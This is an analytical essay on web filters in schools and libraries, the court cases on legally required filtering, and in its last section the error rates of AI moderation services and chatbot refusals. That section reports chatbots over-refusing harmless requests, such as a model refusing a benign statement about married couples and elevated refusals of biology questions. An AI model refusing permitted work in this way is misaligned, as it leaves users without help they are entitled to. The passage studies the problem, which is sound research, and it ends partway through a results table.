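In 2009 Andrew Emitt, a high school senior in Knoxville, Tennessee, used a library computer to look for scholarships for LGBT students. The filter blocked every LGBT organisation he found but allowed the sites of the "ex-gay" groups he searched for, which urge people to change their sexual orientation. The filtering company told him that his school controlled the settings, and school officials dismissed his concerns, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)'s *“Don't Filter Me” Interim Report* (Hampton, 2011). The ACLU sued his district and another, and dozens of Tennessee districts widened access.

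The software came from Blue Coat, which had created an "LGBT" category in 2007 to separate ordinary LGBT sites from sexually explicit ones, so that students could reach the ordinary ones more easily. But many schools saw the category in a list of things to block, assumed that it was explicit or unsuitable for students, and blocked it. Even if the classifier and the category's definition had both been faultless, these schools would still have blocked pages they didn't want to block.

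The ACLU launched its "Don't Filter Me" campaign in February 2011, asking students to test their schools' filters and report what they found. By the end of August it had confirmed 84 reports in 24 states and traced the blocking to categories from six suppliers. Five of the six categories held LGBT sites that weren't explicit, under names such as "Homosexuality", "lifestyles" and "Gay or Lesbian or Bisexual Interest". The sixth, the "Sexuality" category of a database called URL Blacklist, mixed them with explicit sites.

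The campaign also roughly tested what schools had intended, because the ACLU told them what they were blocking and watched how they responded. By mid-June it had sent 24 formal demands, and 75% of those schools had changed their settings. Another 11 changed them without one. Most of the schools it contacted said they had never intended to block LGBT material. Some had thought the category covered explicit material, and others had not known it was turned on. When the campaign ended, the ACLU (2012) again reported that most schools had been unaware of what their filters did.

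This is decent evidence that deliberate choice was the less common cause, but it isn't conclusive. Schools that received a letter from the ACLU faced a possible lawsuit, so they had good reason to say the blocking was accidental. The 84 reports also can't show how common such blocking was, because they came from people who had gone looking for it.

Vendors responded differently. Lightspeed deleted its LGBT category and Fortinet agreed to do the same, so that each site would go under a general subject. M86 renamed its category and broadened the description. Websense told schools that they didn't need the category to block pornography, but kept it because private customers might want it. Keeping a separate category gives whoever sets the filter more control, since a company that wants to block LGBT sites can do so precisely. It also leaves schools with an option they had repeatedly misunderstood.

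### PFLAG v. Camdenton

The ACLU had to sue only one district during the campaign, Camdenton R-III in Missouri, which had about 4,100 students and used the free URL Blacklist. The plaintiffs were four organisations with websites for LGBT people, including PFLAG (Parents, Families, and Friends of Lesbians and Gays), and a student identified in court papers as Jane Doe. Judge Nanette Laughrey's *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, 2012) gives an unusually detailed account of how one category went wrong.

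Camdenton R-III School District had switched on four of URL Blacklist's lists: advertisements, pornography, "mixed adult" and "sexuality". In *Defendants' Suggestions in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss*, the district's lawyers said the "sexuality" list was meant to catch inappropriate material that the pornography and adult lists missed. They added that the district did not block any category called "LGBT" and that students could open several LGBT-supportive sites, including that of Campus Pride, one of the plaintiffs.

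URL Blacklist compiled its lists partly from DMOZ, a volunteer-run directory of good informational websites. DMOZ had one section called "sexuality" and a separate one called "gay, lesbian, and bisexual", with subsections on history, law, politics and religion. More than 99% of the sites in each section were on URL Blacklist's "sexuality" list. Ordinary classification errors would not produce this pattern, because a classifier that made errors because of vocabulary would catch some of the sites on gay legal history and miss others.

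URL Blacklist put most sites that condemned homosexuality under "religion", which Camdenton left open, but it put Evangelicals Concerned, a religious site that supported gay people, under the blocked category "sexuality". A student researching homosexuality at school would therefore have found sites condemning it much more easily than sites supporting gay people.

PFLAG picked 41 supportive sites that URL Blacklist blocked, and the plaintiffs ran them through five other filters designed for schools. None of the five blocked any of the sites as prohibited by CIPA, which shows that a school could comply with the law without blocking them. Because PFLAG picked only blocked sites, the test does not measure how often URL Blacklist blocked supportive sites in general.

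URL Blacklist was also bad at stopping pornography. David Hinkle, who developed a rival product called CIPAFilter, tested both on 500 sexually explicit sites. URL Blacklist missed about 30% of them and CIPAFilter missed 3.2%. CIPAFilter also classed only 2.4% of the sites on the "sexuality" list as prohibited by CIPA. Hinkle had an obvious interest in these results, and the 2.4% depended on his own software's classifications. Laughrey sometimes described the 30% as the failure rate of the "sexuality" list and sometimes as that of URL Blacklist as a whole. If Hinkle tested only the "sexuality" list, Camdenton's filter would have missed fewer sites, because it also used the pornography and adult lists. But the district seems to have had no better figures, and the gap between the two products is so large that even considerable bias would not explain all of it.

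Laughrey found that Camdenton was discriminating on purpose. Her main reason was that the district had kept the list after the ACLU explained the problem in two letters. It had unblocked four sites named in the letters, but its superintendent, Tim Hadfield, testified that it had done nothing to find others. She also relied on the list's poor record of blocking pornography, which did not fit the district's stated aim, and on public remarks. A school board member, John Beckett, had expressed concern about students visiting "websites saying it's okay to be gay", and all thirteen residents who spoke at a public meeting had supported the district's position.

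The inference from the list's poor performance is the weakest part of the argument, because a small district might keep a bad free product just because it costs nothing and nobody wants to set up another one. Beckett's remark is much stronger evidence, but he was only one board member. The findings were also provisional, because Laughrey made them while deciding whether to order a change before a full trial, and no trial took place.

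#### Why the right to ask was not enough

Camdenton's best defence was that anyone who met a blocked page could request an override by form, and staff would check the site and answer within 24 hours. Over five or six years the district received about 2,000 requests and granted around 80% of them. These figures are a rare direct measure of how well the filter matched what the district wanted, because staff reviewed the blocks individually. They cover only the blocks that someone challenged, on any subject, so the district would probably have reversed a good deal less than 80% of all blocks.

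Laughrey decided that having to ask for access was itself a burden. The request form had a field for a username based on the student's real name. The network administrator testified that students could type anything there, but the form carried a warning that they would get no email reply without the right username. Students who did not log in with a school ID got the filter settings meant for kindergartners. Jane Doe said she was afraid that a request would draw attention to her and lead to more taunting. Laughrey reasoned that even if the process were anonymous, only students looking for supportive material had to ask permission and wait a day, and they would infer that the school thought less of that material. An expert witness who ran school library services in New York City said that students "can't know what sites are unavailable if they're blocked".

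The district argued that nobody had been harmed, since no student had shown that she tried to open the plaintiffs' sites or asked for access and was refused. Laughrey replied that students need not keep trying sites they know are blocked, and that the district harmed the publishers by excluding them for their views, whether or not anyone looked for their sites.

#### The ruling

On 15 February 2012 Laughrey gave the district 30 days to stop using the filter as it was configured, and ordered that any replacement must not discriminate against LGBT-supportive sites. A school library's internet service is not a public forum, so a school may leave out whole subjects if it has a reasonable basis, but it may not take sides on a subject it lets in. Because Camdenton had taken sides, it needed a compelling reason and a filter narrowly designed to serve that reason. Laughrey accepted its only stated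 reason, compliance with CIPA, as compelling. But she found URL Blacklist a poor way to comply, because about a thousand school districts already used CIPAFilter and Camdenton could also have unblocked the DMOZ section itself.

By this reasoning, Laughrey would have applied a more lenient test if Camdenton had blocked everything about LGBT issues, including the hostile sites. The filter would then have been easier to defend, even though it would have kept more from students.

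The day before the order, the district had told the court that URL Blacklist's maker had traced the blocking to a "script error", according to the court's *Consent Judgment* (2012), which ended the case in April. Correcting the error unblocked some of the sites, and the district manually unblocked the rest of those named in the lawsuit. If that account is right, all three causes contributed in Camdenton. A programming mistake produced a badly designed category, and the district kept using it after being told what it contained.

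Under the settlement, Camdenton had to put the named sites on a permanent list of allowed sites and check the "sexuality" category for others. Every three months for 18 months, it also had to hand over a list of what that category had blocked. It paid $125,000 in legal costs but admitted no discrimination, and its lawyer told Education Week (2012) that he thought Camdenton would eventually have won.

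### What newer records show

The Rockwood school district, about 150 miles from Camdenton, uses a filter called ContentKeeper. The Markup found that the district blocked the filter's "human sexuality" category for students of all ages, with exceptions for high schoolers. Middle school students could not open the website of the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention for young LGBT people, but they could open that of Focus on the Family, a Christian group that publishes anti-LGBT material. Rockwood's chief information officer, Bob Deneau, had not heard of the Camdenton case.

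The Markup asked 26 districts for records of what their filters blocked, and 16 of them, in 11 states, provided some. Rockwood's records listed nearly 50 sites as blocked under "human sexuality". They included dating sites as well as advocacy groups, but none hosted pornographic images. Securly, a filter used in more than 20,000 schools, has a "sexual content" category, which it defines as sexual-health and LGBT advocacy websites that contain no pornography. The name could easily mislead a busy administrator, but a school that reads the definition can avoid the mistake. Seattle's schools, which use Securly, left the category unblocked.

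Blocking in Katy, Texas, was more clearly a deliberate choice. After a student appealed, the school board unblocked the "human sexuality" category for high schoolers. By the time Anne Russey, a parent, asked it to unblock the Trevor Project in elementary schools as well, the board knew what the category contained, and it refused.

The 16 districts logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in about a month, but that total is almost useless for measuring mistakes. It includes advertisements and images that the filter removed from pages it otherwise allowed. The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* explains that the records do not show whether a student, a teacher or a visitor tried to open a page. Officials in Rockwood and in Manatee County, Florida, said their filters blocked sites such as cdc.gov only for guests, who get stricter settings. In eight of the 13 districts that released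 categories, filters blocked pages labelled "sex education" or "abortion", but the logs alone cannot show how many of those blocks affected students.

Nobody can work out from these logs what share of the blocks were errors without people reviewing a sample of the blocked pages. The logs also don't record how many harmless pages the filters let through, so nobody can use them to compare the false-positive rate for LGBT or health pages with the rate for other subjects. Category totals can also hide health blocks altogether. Maya Perez, a student in Fort Worth, Texas, found "page after page" blocked while researching abortion access. The district's list of blocked categories did not include "abortion", but its filter had blocked news sites 648 times in two days and education sites about 3,800 times, and some of the pages she tried to open may have been among them.

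The sample was not nationally representative either, because The Markup started with the 15 districts that had banned the most library books and added others for various reasons, such as the filter they used. Its records are good evidence that certain kinds of blocking exist, but not of how many American students encounter them.

Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel (2025) surveyed 1,006 teachers, 1,316 high school students and 1,028 parents nationally in the summer of 2024 for *Out of Step*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group. About 28% of the teachers said their school blocks LGBT-related content. Among teachers whose schools use filters, 71% said a filter had kept students from something they needed for an assignment, and 68% of students said the same.

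Teachers were also about twice as likely to think that filters single out content about reproductive health (46%) or sexual orientation (42%) as content about immigrant students (24%) or students of colour (22%). These figures measure impressions, because the question, printed with them in CDT's slides for *Out of Step* (2025), asked whether teachers agreed with a statement beginning "I feel like content that's associated with…". The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive’ Than Expected, New Data Shows* reported that about half of teachers said information about reproductive health or sexual orientation "is blocked", which is a stronger claim than the question supports.

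Teachers may not know their school's settings very well. Only 92% said their school blocks explicit content, though nearly all schools are required to. Special education teachers reported LGBT blocking more often than other teachers (35% vs. 23%), perhaps because they work in different schools or notice it more. This kind of blocking is probably neither universal nor rare, but I would not put much weight on the survey's exact percentage.

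### The case for strict settings

Some of the people who choose strict settings are mainly worried about letting unsuitable material through. Steve Dantinne, who ran technology for the schools in Vineland, New Jersey, said his goal would always be to "err on the side of caution, for the parents, for the students" (Quillen, 2011, *ACLU Puts Pressure on Districts to Ease Internet Filtering*). His department had blocked Blue Coat's LGBT category as a precaution, and he conceded that he should have looked more closely at what it contained. The Alliance Defense Fund, a Christian legal group, advised Gwinnett County in Georgia to keep the same category blocked, saying that unblocking it would let through sites with explicit advice about dating and sex. It also argued that choosing web content is a curriculum decision, over which schools have "broad authority".

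Blocking cautiously is reasonable if a wrong block does little harm and someone can quickly reverse it. But only three of the 16 districts in The Markup's records let students ask directly for a site to be unblocked. Cautious blocking may also add little protection. Camdenton's filter blocked supportive sites and still let through a good deal of pornography, while CIPAFilter blocked fewer supportive sites and let through less pornography. A school worried about dating sites could block those sites specifically.

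Other supporters of strict settings object to the material itself, and better classifiers would not change their minds. One parent at the Camdenton meeting said that if children could see these sites outside the home, "you usurp the authority of the parents". David Krueger of the Missouri Baptist Convention told The Pathway, a Baptist newspaper, that the lawsuit was an attempt "to normalize homosexuality within the culture". In CDT's survey, 32% of parents and 17% of students also said that schools should block LGBT-related content. Laird and colleagues write that schools block this material more than either group thinks appropriate, but 28% of teachers report such blocking, a smaller share than the 32% of parents who support it.

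Parents' authority is hard to appeal to here because a school filter applies one decision to every family. It overrides Russey in Katy just as an open filter would override the parent in Camdenton. Only 15% of the parents in the survey said their school had ever asked what it should block. Beckett, the Camdenton board member, wanted students to get a parent's consent before opening LGBT sites. That would let each family decide, but a student who has not told their parents they are gay would have to do so, or come close to it, to read the Trevor Project's website.

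## What have courts decided about filters that the law requires?

In the leading cases on filters, judges have mostly asked who chose the filter, whose reading it limits and what that person can do about a wrong block, and none has named an error rate above which a filter becomes unlawful. Three justices of the US Supreme Court could therefore condemn a filtering law in 2003 and join an opinion in favour of filters in 2004.

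The main issue in most of the American cases is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Judges apply one of three tests. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that it is pursuing a compelling aim by the least restrictive means, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show that the law serves an important aim without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Under rational-basis review, it needs only a plausible reason for the law. A law that requires an error-prone filter is likely to be struck down under the first test and likely to survive under the last, so lawyers have spent more time arguing about which test applies than about the filter's errors.

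### Libraries that filtered everyone

The first important ruling came from Virginia, where the Loudoun County library system filtered all its public computers, for adults as well as children. To get a page unblocked, an adult had to submit a written request with a name, telephone number and reason, and staff would decide whether to grant it. In *Mainstream Loudoun v. Board of Trustees* (1998), Judge Leonie Brinkema applied strict scrutiny and struck the policy down. She objected that it held adults to a standard meant for children and that the library had left blocking decisions to a vendor whose criteria were secret. She also thought the request requirement would deter people from seeking access. The library did not appeal.

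Two years later Congress passed CIPA, which requires libraries to filter internet access if they accept either of two kinds of federal money. One is a discount on internet access, worth $58.5 million to libraries in the year to June 2002. The other is a grant programme for which Congress set aside more than $149 million in the 2002 fiscal year. The filter must run on all of a library's internet computers, including the ones its staff use. It must guard against obscene images and child pornography for every user, and against images that are "harmful to minors" when the user is a minor. The Act does not limit how much else the filter may block.

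When librarians and others challenged the law, Becker and two fellow judges held that a library offering internet access creates a public forum, a place the government has opened for speech. Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and the law failed it because of the findings about filter errors. The judges concluded that nobody could then build a filter that avoided both overblocking and underblocking a substantial amount of speech. They also found that no vendor's categories matched CIPA's legal definitions, so even a filter that made no mistakes by its vendor's standard would have blocked the wrong set of pages.

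The judges had fairly ordinary alternatives in mind. A library could punish patrons who looked at illegal material, put unfiltered computers where staff could see them, install privacy screens or ask for a parent's consent. The government replied that CIPA lets staff switch the filter off, but the judges thought some patrons would be too embarrassed to ask.

### The promise to switch it off

The Supreme Court reversed the trial court in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four of the six, compared filtering to choosing books. Most libraries don't stock pornography, and they don't have to prove that they had no less restrictive way to keep it off the shelves. Because a library can't review every web page, he thought it reasonable to exclude broad categories. On this view strict scrutiny did not apply, so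 the less restrictive alternatives that had impressed the trial judges were irrelevant.

Rehnquist did not dispute that filters block harmless pages, but he wrote that any constitutional problem this raised was removed by how easily patrons could have the filter disabled. He relied partly on Solicitor General Theodore Olson, who had told the justices that a librarian could unblock a site or turn off the whole filter on request, without the patron having to explain why. Rehnquist wrote that some patrons might be too shy to ask, but that the Constitution does not guarantee access to information "without any risk of embarrassment".

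Rehnquist's opinion had only four votes, one short of a majority, and the two other justices who voted to uphold the law attached conditions. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "there is little to this case" if a librarian will unblock material for an adult without significant delay. If a library could not or would not do so, its patrons could bring a separate lawsuit about that library. Justice Stephen Breyer wanted a tougher test than Rehnquist's, asking whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the law's benefits. He accepted that filters block some material they shouldn't and miss some they should block, but nobody had shown him a clearly better alternative. He considered asking a librarian a small burden, since readers already had to ask for books in closed stacks and wait for loans from other libraries.

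Justice David Souter, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, said he would not have dissented if he had believed that adults could get an unfiltered computer simply by asking. Under the Act, staff "may" disable the filter only for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes", and they are not required to do so. The Federal Communications Commission, which wrote the rules for the discount programme, had declined to say when libraries should unblock anything. The trial judges had also written that unblocking could take days and might be unavailable at small branches, but Kennedy discounted this because it did not appear to be a specific finding.

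So Kennedy and Souter agreed on what would make the law acceptable but disagreed about whether libraries would do it. If Kennedy and Breyer had shared Souter's doubts, there could have been five votes against CIPA, though Kennedy might still have preferred to wait for a lawsuit about a particular library.

Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that patrons rarely know what a filter is hiding, so even with a prompt and friendly librarian, they can't tell whether it is worth asking for a site to be unblocked. He compared filtering to keeping a significant part of every library's collection in "unmarked, locked rooms". This analogy is better than Breyer's closed stacks, because a book in closed stacks is still in the catalogue. Stevens objected to Congress imposing filters on every computer in the 93% of libraries that had not already made that choice. He accepted that the other 7% had acted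 lawfully, and he had no objection to a local library trying out filters for children.

### One library that refused

*United States v. American Library Association*, a 2003 article in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, observed that most of the justices seemed to think the law might require libraries to disable filters for adults on request. If so, libraries could have accepted the funding and still offered unfiltered access to any adult who asked for it.

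The North Central Regional Library District in Washington State tested that reading by refusing to turn its filter off for anyone. Staff would review a blocked site on request and unblock it if it fitted the library's policy. Sarah Bradburn, who had wanted to research youth tobacco use, two other library users and a gun-rights group brought the kind of lawsuit that Kennedy had left room for.

In *Bradburn v. North Central Regional Library District* (2010), the Washington Supreme Court held 6–3 that the library's policy was consistent with the state constitution, reasoning much as Rehnquist had that a library need not collect everything. In 2012, a federal judge upheld the policy under the First Amendment. Although Olson's assurance had helped to save CIPA, a library could therefore depart from it and still win in court, at least if it reviewed individual sites.

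In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that library users cannot invoke a right to receive information to challenge the removal of printed books. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. If judges apply the same reasoning to filters, adults in those three states will find it very hard to challenge a public library's wrong blocks in court.

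### When parents do the choosing

COPA, the 1998 law that Stark's tests were about, made it a crime for websites to post material "harmful to minors" for commercial purposes, although a publisher who checked visitors' ages had a defence. The law's opponents argued that parents could install filters instead, so the ACLU, which had attacked filters in the library case, now had to argue that they worked.

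In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Supreme Court (2004) left a temporary block on COPA in place and sent the case back for trial. Kennedy wrote for a majority of five, which according to FindLaw included Stevens, Souter and Ginsburg, the three dissenters from the library case. The majority knew that filters were imperfect, but a filter at home restricts one household's reading and an adult there can turn it off, whereas a criminal law restricts what publishers can offer everyone. Congress could encourage parents to use filters without threatening anyone with prison. *Ashcroft v. ACLU II* (2004), another article in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, explained that the government had to prove its law would work better than less restrictive options.

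The government now had to show more than that filters let some pornography through, because COPA would also have let some through, including much of what foreign sites posted.

Breyer dissented. He argued that filters already existed, so the real choice was between filters alone and filters plus COPA, which is a fair point. Although he had found the same software good enough for CIPA a year earlier, he also listed its weaknesses: it missed things, cost money, blocked too much and needed parents who were willing and able to use it.

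*Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (2004), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, expressed doubt that a trial would change the result. The trial left the result unchanged, and in March 2007 Judge Lowell Reed blocked COPA permanently. He found that filters generally stopped about 95% of sexually explicit material and that parents could adjust them to suit a particular child. That figure is closer to Stark's results for popular searches than to those for the search-engine indexes. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2008 and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case again in January 2009, so COPA never took effect.

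The difference from the library cases makes sense given who sets the filter. A parent who finds that a filter blocks too much can change, replace or remove it, and the mistake affects one family. But this reasoning accounts only for the parent's position, even though the filter's mistakes affect the child. Neither Kennedy nor Reed had to decide what happens to a teenager whose parents' filter blocks a page on contraception.

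### When nobody gets to choose

Ten weeks after the 2004 decision, a federal judge in Philadelphia ruled on a Pennsylvania law that gave parents and readers no say in what was blocked. It required internet providers to block child pornography sites that the state attorney general identified. Providers mostly did this by blocking numeric addresses that those sites shared with others. To block fewer than 400 illegal sites, they also blocked more than 1.1 million innocent ones.

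In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), Judge Jan DuBois struck down Pennsylvania's law, and the state did not appeal. The state had argued that providers were to blame for choosing a crude method. DuBois held the law responsible because providers had no practical way to block more precisely. If he had accepted the state's argument, legislators could have required blocking that only a bad filter could do and then denied responsibility for the filter's errors. He struck down the law because of its overblocking even though nobody has a right to child pornography and the state had a very strong reason to block it.

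### Age checks instead of filters

In June 2025, filters lost much of their legal value as an alternative. Texas had passed H.B. 1181, which requires a commercial site to check that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The pornography industry sued and, as in the COPA case, suggested that Texas could encourage parents to install filters instead.

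In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined the majority against COPA, applied intermediate scrutiny, which doesn't require a state to pick the least restrictive method. The filter argument therefore failed even on the assumption that filters are "equally or more effective", so nobody had to measure how well they work. Thomas described the COPA decision as narrow and tied to the internet of its day. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* notes that the COPA decision compared filters with the age-checking technology that existed then.

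In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan called for strict scrutiny, under which Texas would have had to show that alternatives such as filters were worse. But she allowed that Texas might be right that filters can't "equal, or even approach" age checks in effectiveness, in which case the law would have passed that test.

The decision did not overrule the COPA case. *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, considers the decision's impact limited, because only sexual content can be protected speech for adults but not for minors. A state that wanted to keep teenagers away from posts about dieting or drugs could not simply apply Thomas's reasoning.

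Thomas also used Rehnquist's remark about embarrassment. Pornography users had said that age checks would scare them off, and Thomas cited the library case as having held that the embarrassment of asking a librarian did not count as a burden. Six justices signed Thomas's opinion, whereas only four had signed Rehnquist's in 2003.

### Texas tries to make platforms filter

Another Texas law, HB 18, comes closer to CIPA. It requires social media companies to have a strategy for keeping users they know are minors away from several kinds of content, including anything that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" self-harm, eating disorders, substance abuse or bullying. A trial judge blocked this requirement in August 2024, holding that it violated the First Amendment and conflicted with Section 230, a federal law under which an online service does not count as the publisher of what other people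 post.

On 24 July 2026 the Fifth Circuit kept HB 18's filtering duty blocked. Douglas (2026), in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, relied only on Section 230 and left the First Amendment question open. She reasoned that Texas could not punish companies for failing to screen other people's posts, however it phrased the duty. On her account, one purpose of Section 230 is to avoid lopsided incentives. A company that is liable for what it leaves up, but never for what it takes down, will tend to take down too much. HB 18 would have penalised inadequate filtering but not excessive filtering.

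Judge James Ho, dissenting in part, thought companies should be held responsible for how they select posts for a child's feed, since the Supreme Court now regards that selection as the companies' own speech. He also pointed out that HB 18 requires reasonable steps, so a company would not break the law just because its filter missed one harmful post. This addresses the concern that filters will miss harmful posts, but not the concern that they will block harmless ones.

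Douglas held that the users who feared their posts would be wrongly blocked had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because it was speculative whether platforms would filter their posts. One of them, Brandon Closson, posts about living with bipolar disorder. He worried that a filter would mistake his comic video of a gorilla drinking beer, which warns against a last drinking spree before getting sober, for promotion of alcohol. A YouTube executive had said that the company "may need" to be overinclusive, but Douglas replied that this was little evidence of what YouTube would probably do.

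The users had to show a substantial risk that at least one platform would restrict at least one plaintiff's speech because of the law. That rule is awkward to apply to a classifier's errors, because nobody can predict which posts it will get wrong, even when its error rate makes some mistakes nearly certain. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless posts about mental health, and its errors are independent, someone with 200 such posts has an 87% chance of having at least one blocked. The plaintiffs had no such figure. Even with one, they would have had to show that the company was filtering because of HB 18 and not under its own rules.

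The decision concerns a preliminary order, so neither case is over. The appeals court sent the users' case back to the trial judge, and Douglas left open the possibility that they could fix their claim. NetChoice, a trade association that helped bring the successful challenge, said the ruling lets parents decide what their families see online. This is the same argument as in the COPA case, but the court did not adopt it here.

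### Phones and chatbots

Some states want to move the control onto the device. Utah passed a law in 2021 that would require manufacturers to turn on a pornography filter by default on phones and tablets, but it takes effect only after five other states have done the same. Texas's App Store Accountability Act instead requires proof of age to download an app. An appeals court let it take effect in May while judges consider it further, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026). The Supreme Court received a request in June to undo that order, according to its docket for *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026).

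In California, SB 243 has limited chatbot content since January 2026. A company that runs a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from producing sexually explicit images for users the company knows are minors, or from telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The company must also have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't limit how many harmless replies a company may suppress, and it gives users no right to have a wrong refusal reversed.

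The Section 230 argument that defeated HB 18 would probably be weaker against a law like California's. Section 230 protects services from liability for information that somebody else provides, and a chatbot composes its own replies. A company challenging such a law would be more likely to need the First Amendment, and judges would then have to address the question about errors that the Fifth Circuit avoided.

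### What the European court asked for

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered legally required filters in *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), a copyright case. A 2019 directive makes large platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they have made their best efforts to block works that copyright owners have identified. In practice, this means using automatic filters, which recognise a song or film clip much more easily than they recognise a parody or a fair quotation. Poland asked the court to annul that part of the directive, arguing that it would lead platforms to block lawful speech.

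The court agreed that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not "distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful uploads, but it upheld the directive because of its safeguards. Platforms need only make their best efforts to prevent infringing uploads, but they must actually keep lawful uploads available. Copyright owners have to supply the information needed to identify their works, and nobody can require a platform to block content if the platform would have to assess independently whether that content is unlawful. Users can complain, and a person must review the complaint.

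The directive is stricter about overblocking than about underblocking, which is the reverse of HB 18. Taken literally, it requires more than any classifier can deliver, and the judges did not say how many mistakes would be too many. Their adviser, Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, had come closer to a standard in 2021, when he argued that platforms should not use a filtering tool where it would produce a significant rate of false positives.

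The court also treated complaints as an additional safeguard, for mistakes that occur despite the other safeguards. In the library case, the American justices had treated the right to ask a librarian as the main safeguard, and Kennedy relied on it almost entirely.

### If people do not ask

The evidence suggests that most people who run into a wrong block don't ask for it to be lifted. Camdenton gets only 8 to 10 unblocking requests a year for every 100 students, whereas about two-thirds of the students in CDT's national survey said that a filter had got in the way of an assignment. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different places and times, but requests would capture most of the wrong blocks only in a very unusual district.

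If people challenge a share *a* of the wrong blocks and staff reverse a share *g* of those, the override leaves a share 1 − *ag* of the wrong blocks in place. At Camdenton's approval rate of about 80%, if people challenged one wrong block in ten, 92% would remain. This estimate is somewhat too high for a library that unblocks sites permanently, since one person's request helps everyone who comes later. It is too low for pages that people never learn exist and so never challenge.

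This evidence doesn't undermine Rehnquist's argument, because he thought that a patron who could get the page by asking had lost nothing that the Constitution protects. It does weaken Breyer's argument. He weighed the harm to speech against the benefits and found the harm small because asking was easy. If nine readers in ten give up, the harm is much larger than he assumed. Kennedy's opinion depends on whether the burden on adults is significant. Low request numbers alone don't show whether it is, because they could mean that readers give up, that the filter makes few mistakes, or that readers find what they need on another page. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to sample the blocked pages and ask the people who tried to open them.

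The objection is weaker for adults who can have the whole filter turned off. They don't need to know what it hides or name an embarrassing page, although asking may still look like a request for pornography. Souter noted that Congress could have required libraries to disable the filter for any adult on request, with no questions asked. A library could also let adults choose once, when they register for a card, so that they never have to speak to anyone about it.

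Under the discount programme, staff may disable the filter only for adults, so a child has to ask for sites to be unblocked one at a time. Souter would have struck CIPA down because of its effect on adults, but even he did not think a child's awkwardness about asking was serious enough to affect the law's constitutionality. Nine years later, in Camdenton, Judge Laughrey took Jane Doe's fear of asking seriously, but the filter in that case favoured one viewpoint over another.

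## How accurate are the classifiers in today's AI products, and for whom?

The filters in the American court cases mostly looked up web addresses in a list. A chatbot has to handle messages that nobody has seen before, and a harmless one can go unanswered in two ways. A separate moderation model, also called a guard model, may give the user's message or the chatbot's reply too high a score for harm. Or the chatbot itself may decline to answer, because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests.

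### Two ways to lose an answer

A guard model tends to react to words and subjects that were common among the bad examples in its training. The company using it can raise its threshold, but a chatbot's own refusals have no such setting. They come from training the chatbot to decline certain requests, which can also make it refuse requests that only look similar. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) gives an extreme example from Llama 3.1-405B, an older Meta model. Asked about the statement "It's normal for married couples to have sexual relations", the model refused to provide information that could facilitate sex "between adults and minors". Researchers usually look for such mistakes by asking harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, a method that the 2023 test set XSTest helped to establish.

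In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested both layers on the same harmless material, 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. They ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation service, asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each page, and reran the whole test regularly through the summer of 2025. The moderation service flagged 2.4% of the pages, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%.

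The two layers made errors on different kinds of content. Violence was the reason for 81.5% of the moderation service's flags, including one on a page describing the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. That flag may have been correct under OpenAI's broad definition of violence. GPT-5 more often cited insulting stereotypes, claims it could not verify or possible defamation, and it usually offered a summary instead.

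GPT-5's lower refusal rate only weakly supports OpenAI's statement that it refuses less than GPT-4.1 did, because most of the difference comes from refusals that gave the length of the page as the reason. These made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals but only 5% of GPT-5's. Without them, the rates are almost the same, at about 1.2% and 1.1%. Length may not have been the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of longer pages. Few people ask a chatbot to repeat encyclopedia pages, so these figures are better evidence of which subjects trigger refusals than of how often ordinary users meet one.

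Users whose messages pass through both layers are exposed to the mistakes of both. Based on earlier research, Dai and colleagues assume that ChatGPT shows a reply only if the model produces it and the moderation service doesn't flag it. If so, the service and GPT-5 together would have blocked between 2.4% and 3.6% of the pages, depending on how many pages both blocked.

When a chatbot refuses a question, users can rarely tell whether the chatbot itself or a separate classifier was responsible, although the remedy depends on which it was. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that Claude 4 Opus refused far more questions about biology than other models did, and attributed the difference to a classifier that its developer, Anthropic, had added. Retraining the chatbot would not have reduced those refusals much.

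### What audits of moderation services found

Amazon, Google and other companies sell moderation services that, like OpenAI's, return scores for their customers to act on. The largest independent test of these services comes from Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries to five services, using four collections of text that people had already labelled as hateful or not. These are the shares of harmless texts that each service wrongly flagged:

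| Service | Long comments (Civil Comments) | Short posts (HateXplain) | Posts with implied stereotypes (SBIC) | Mostly machine-written statements (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
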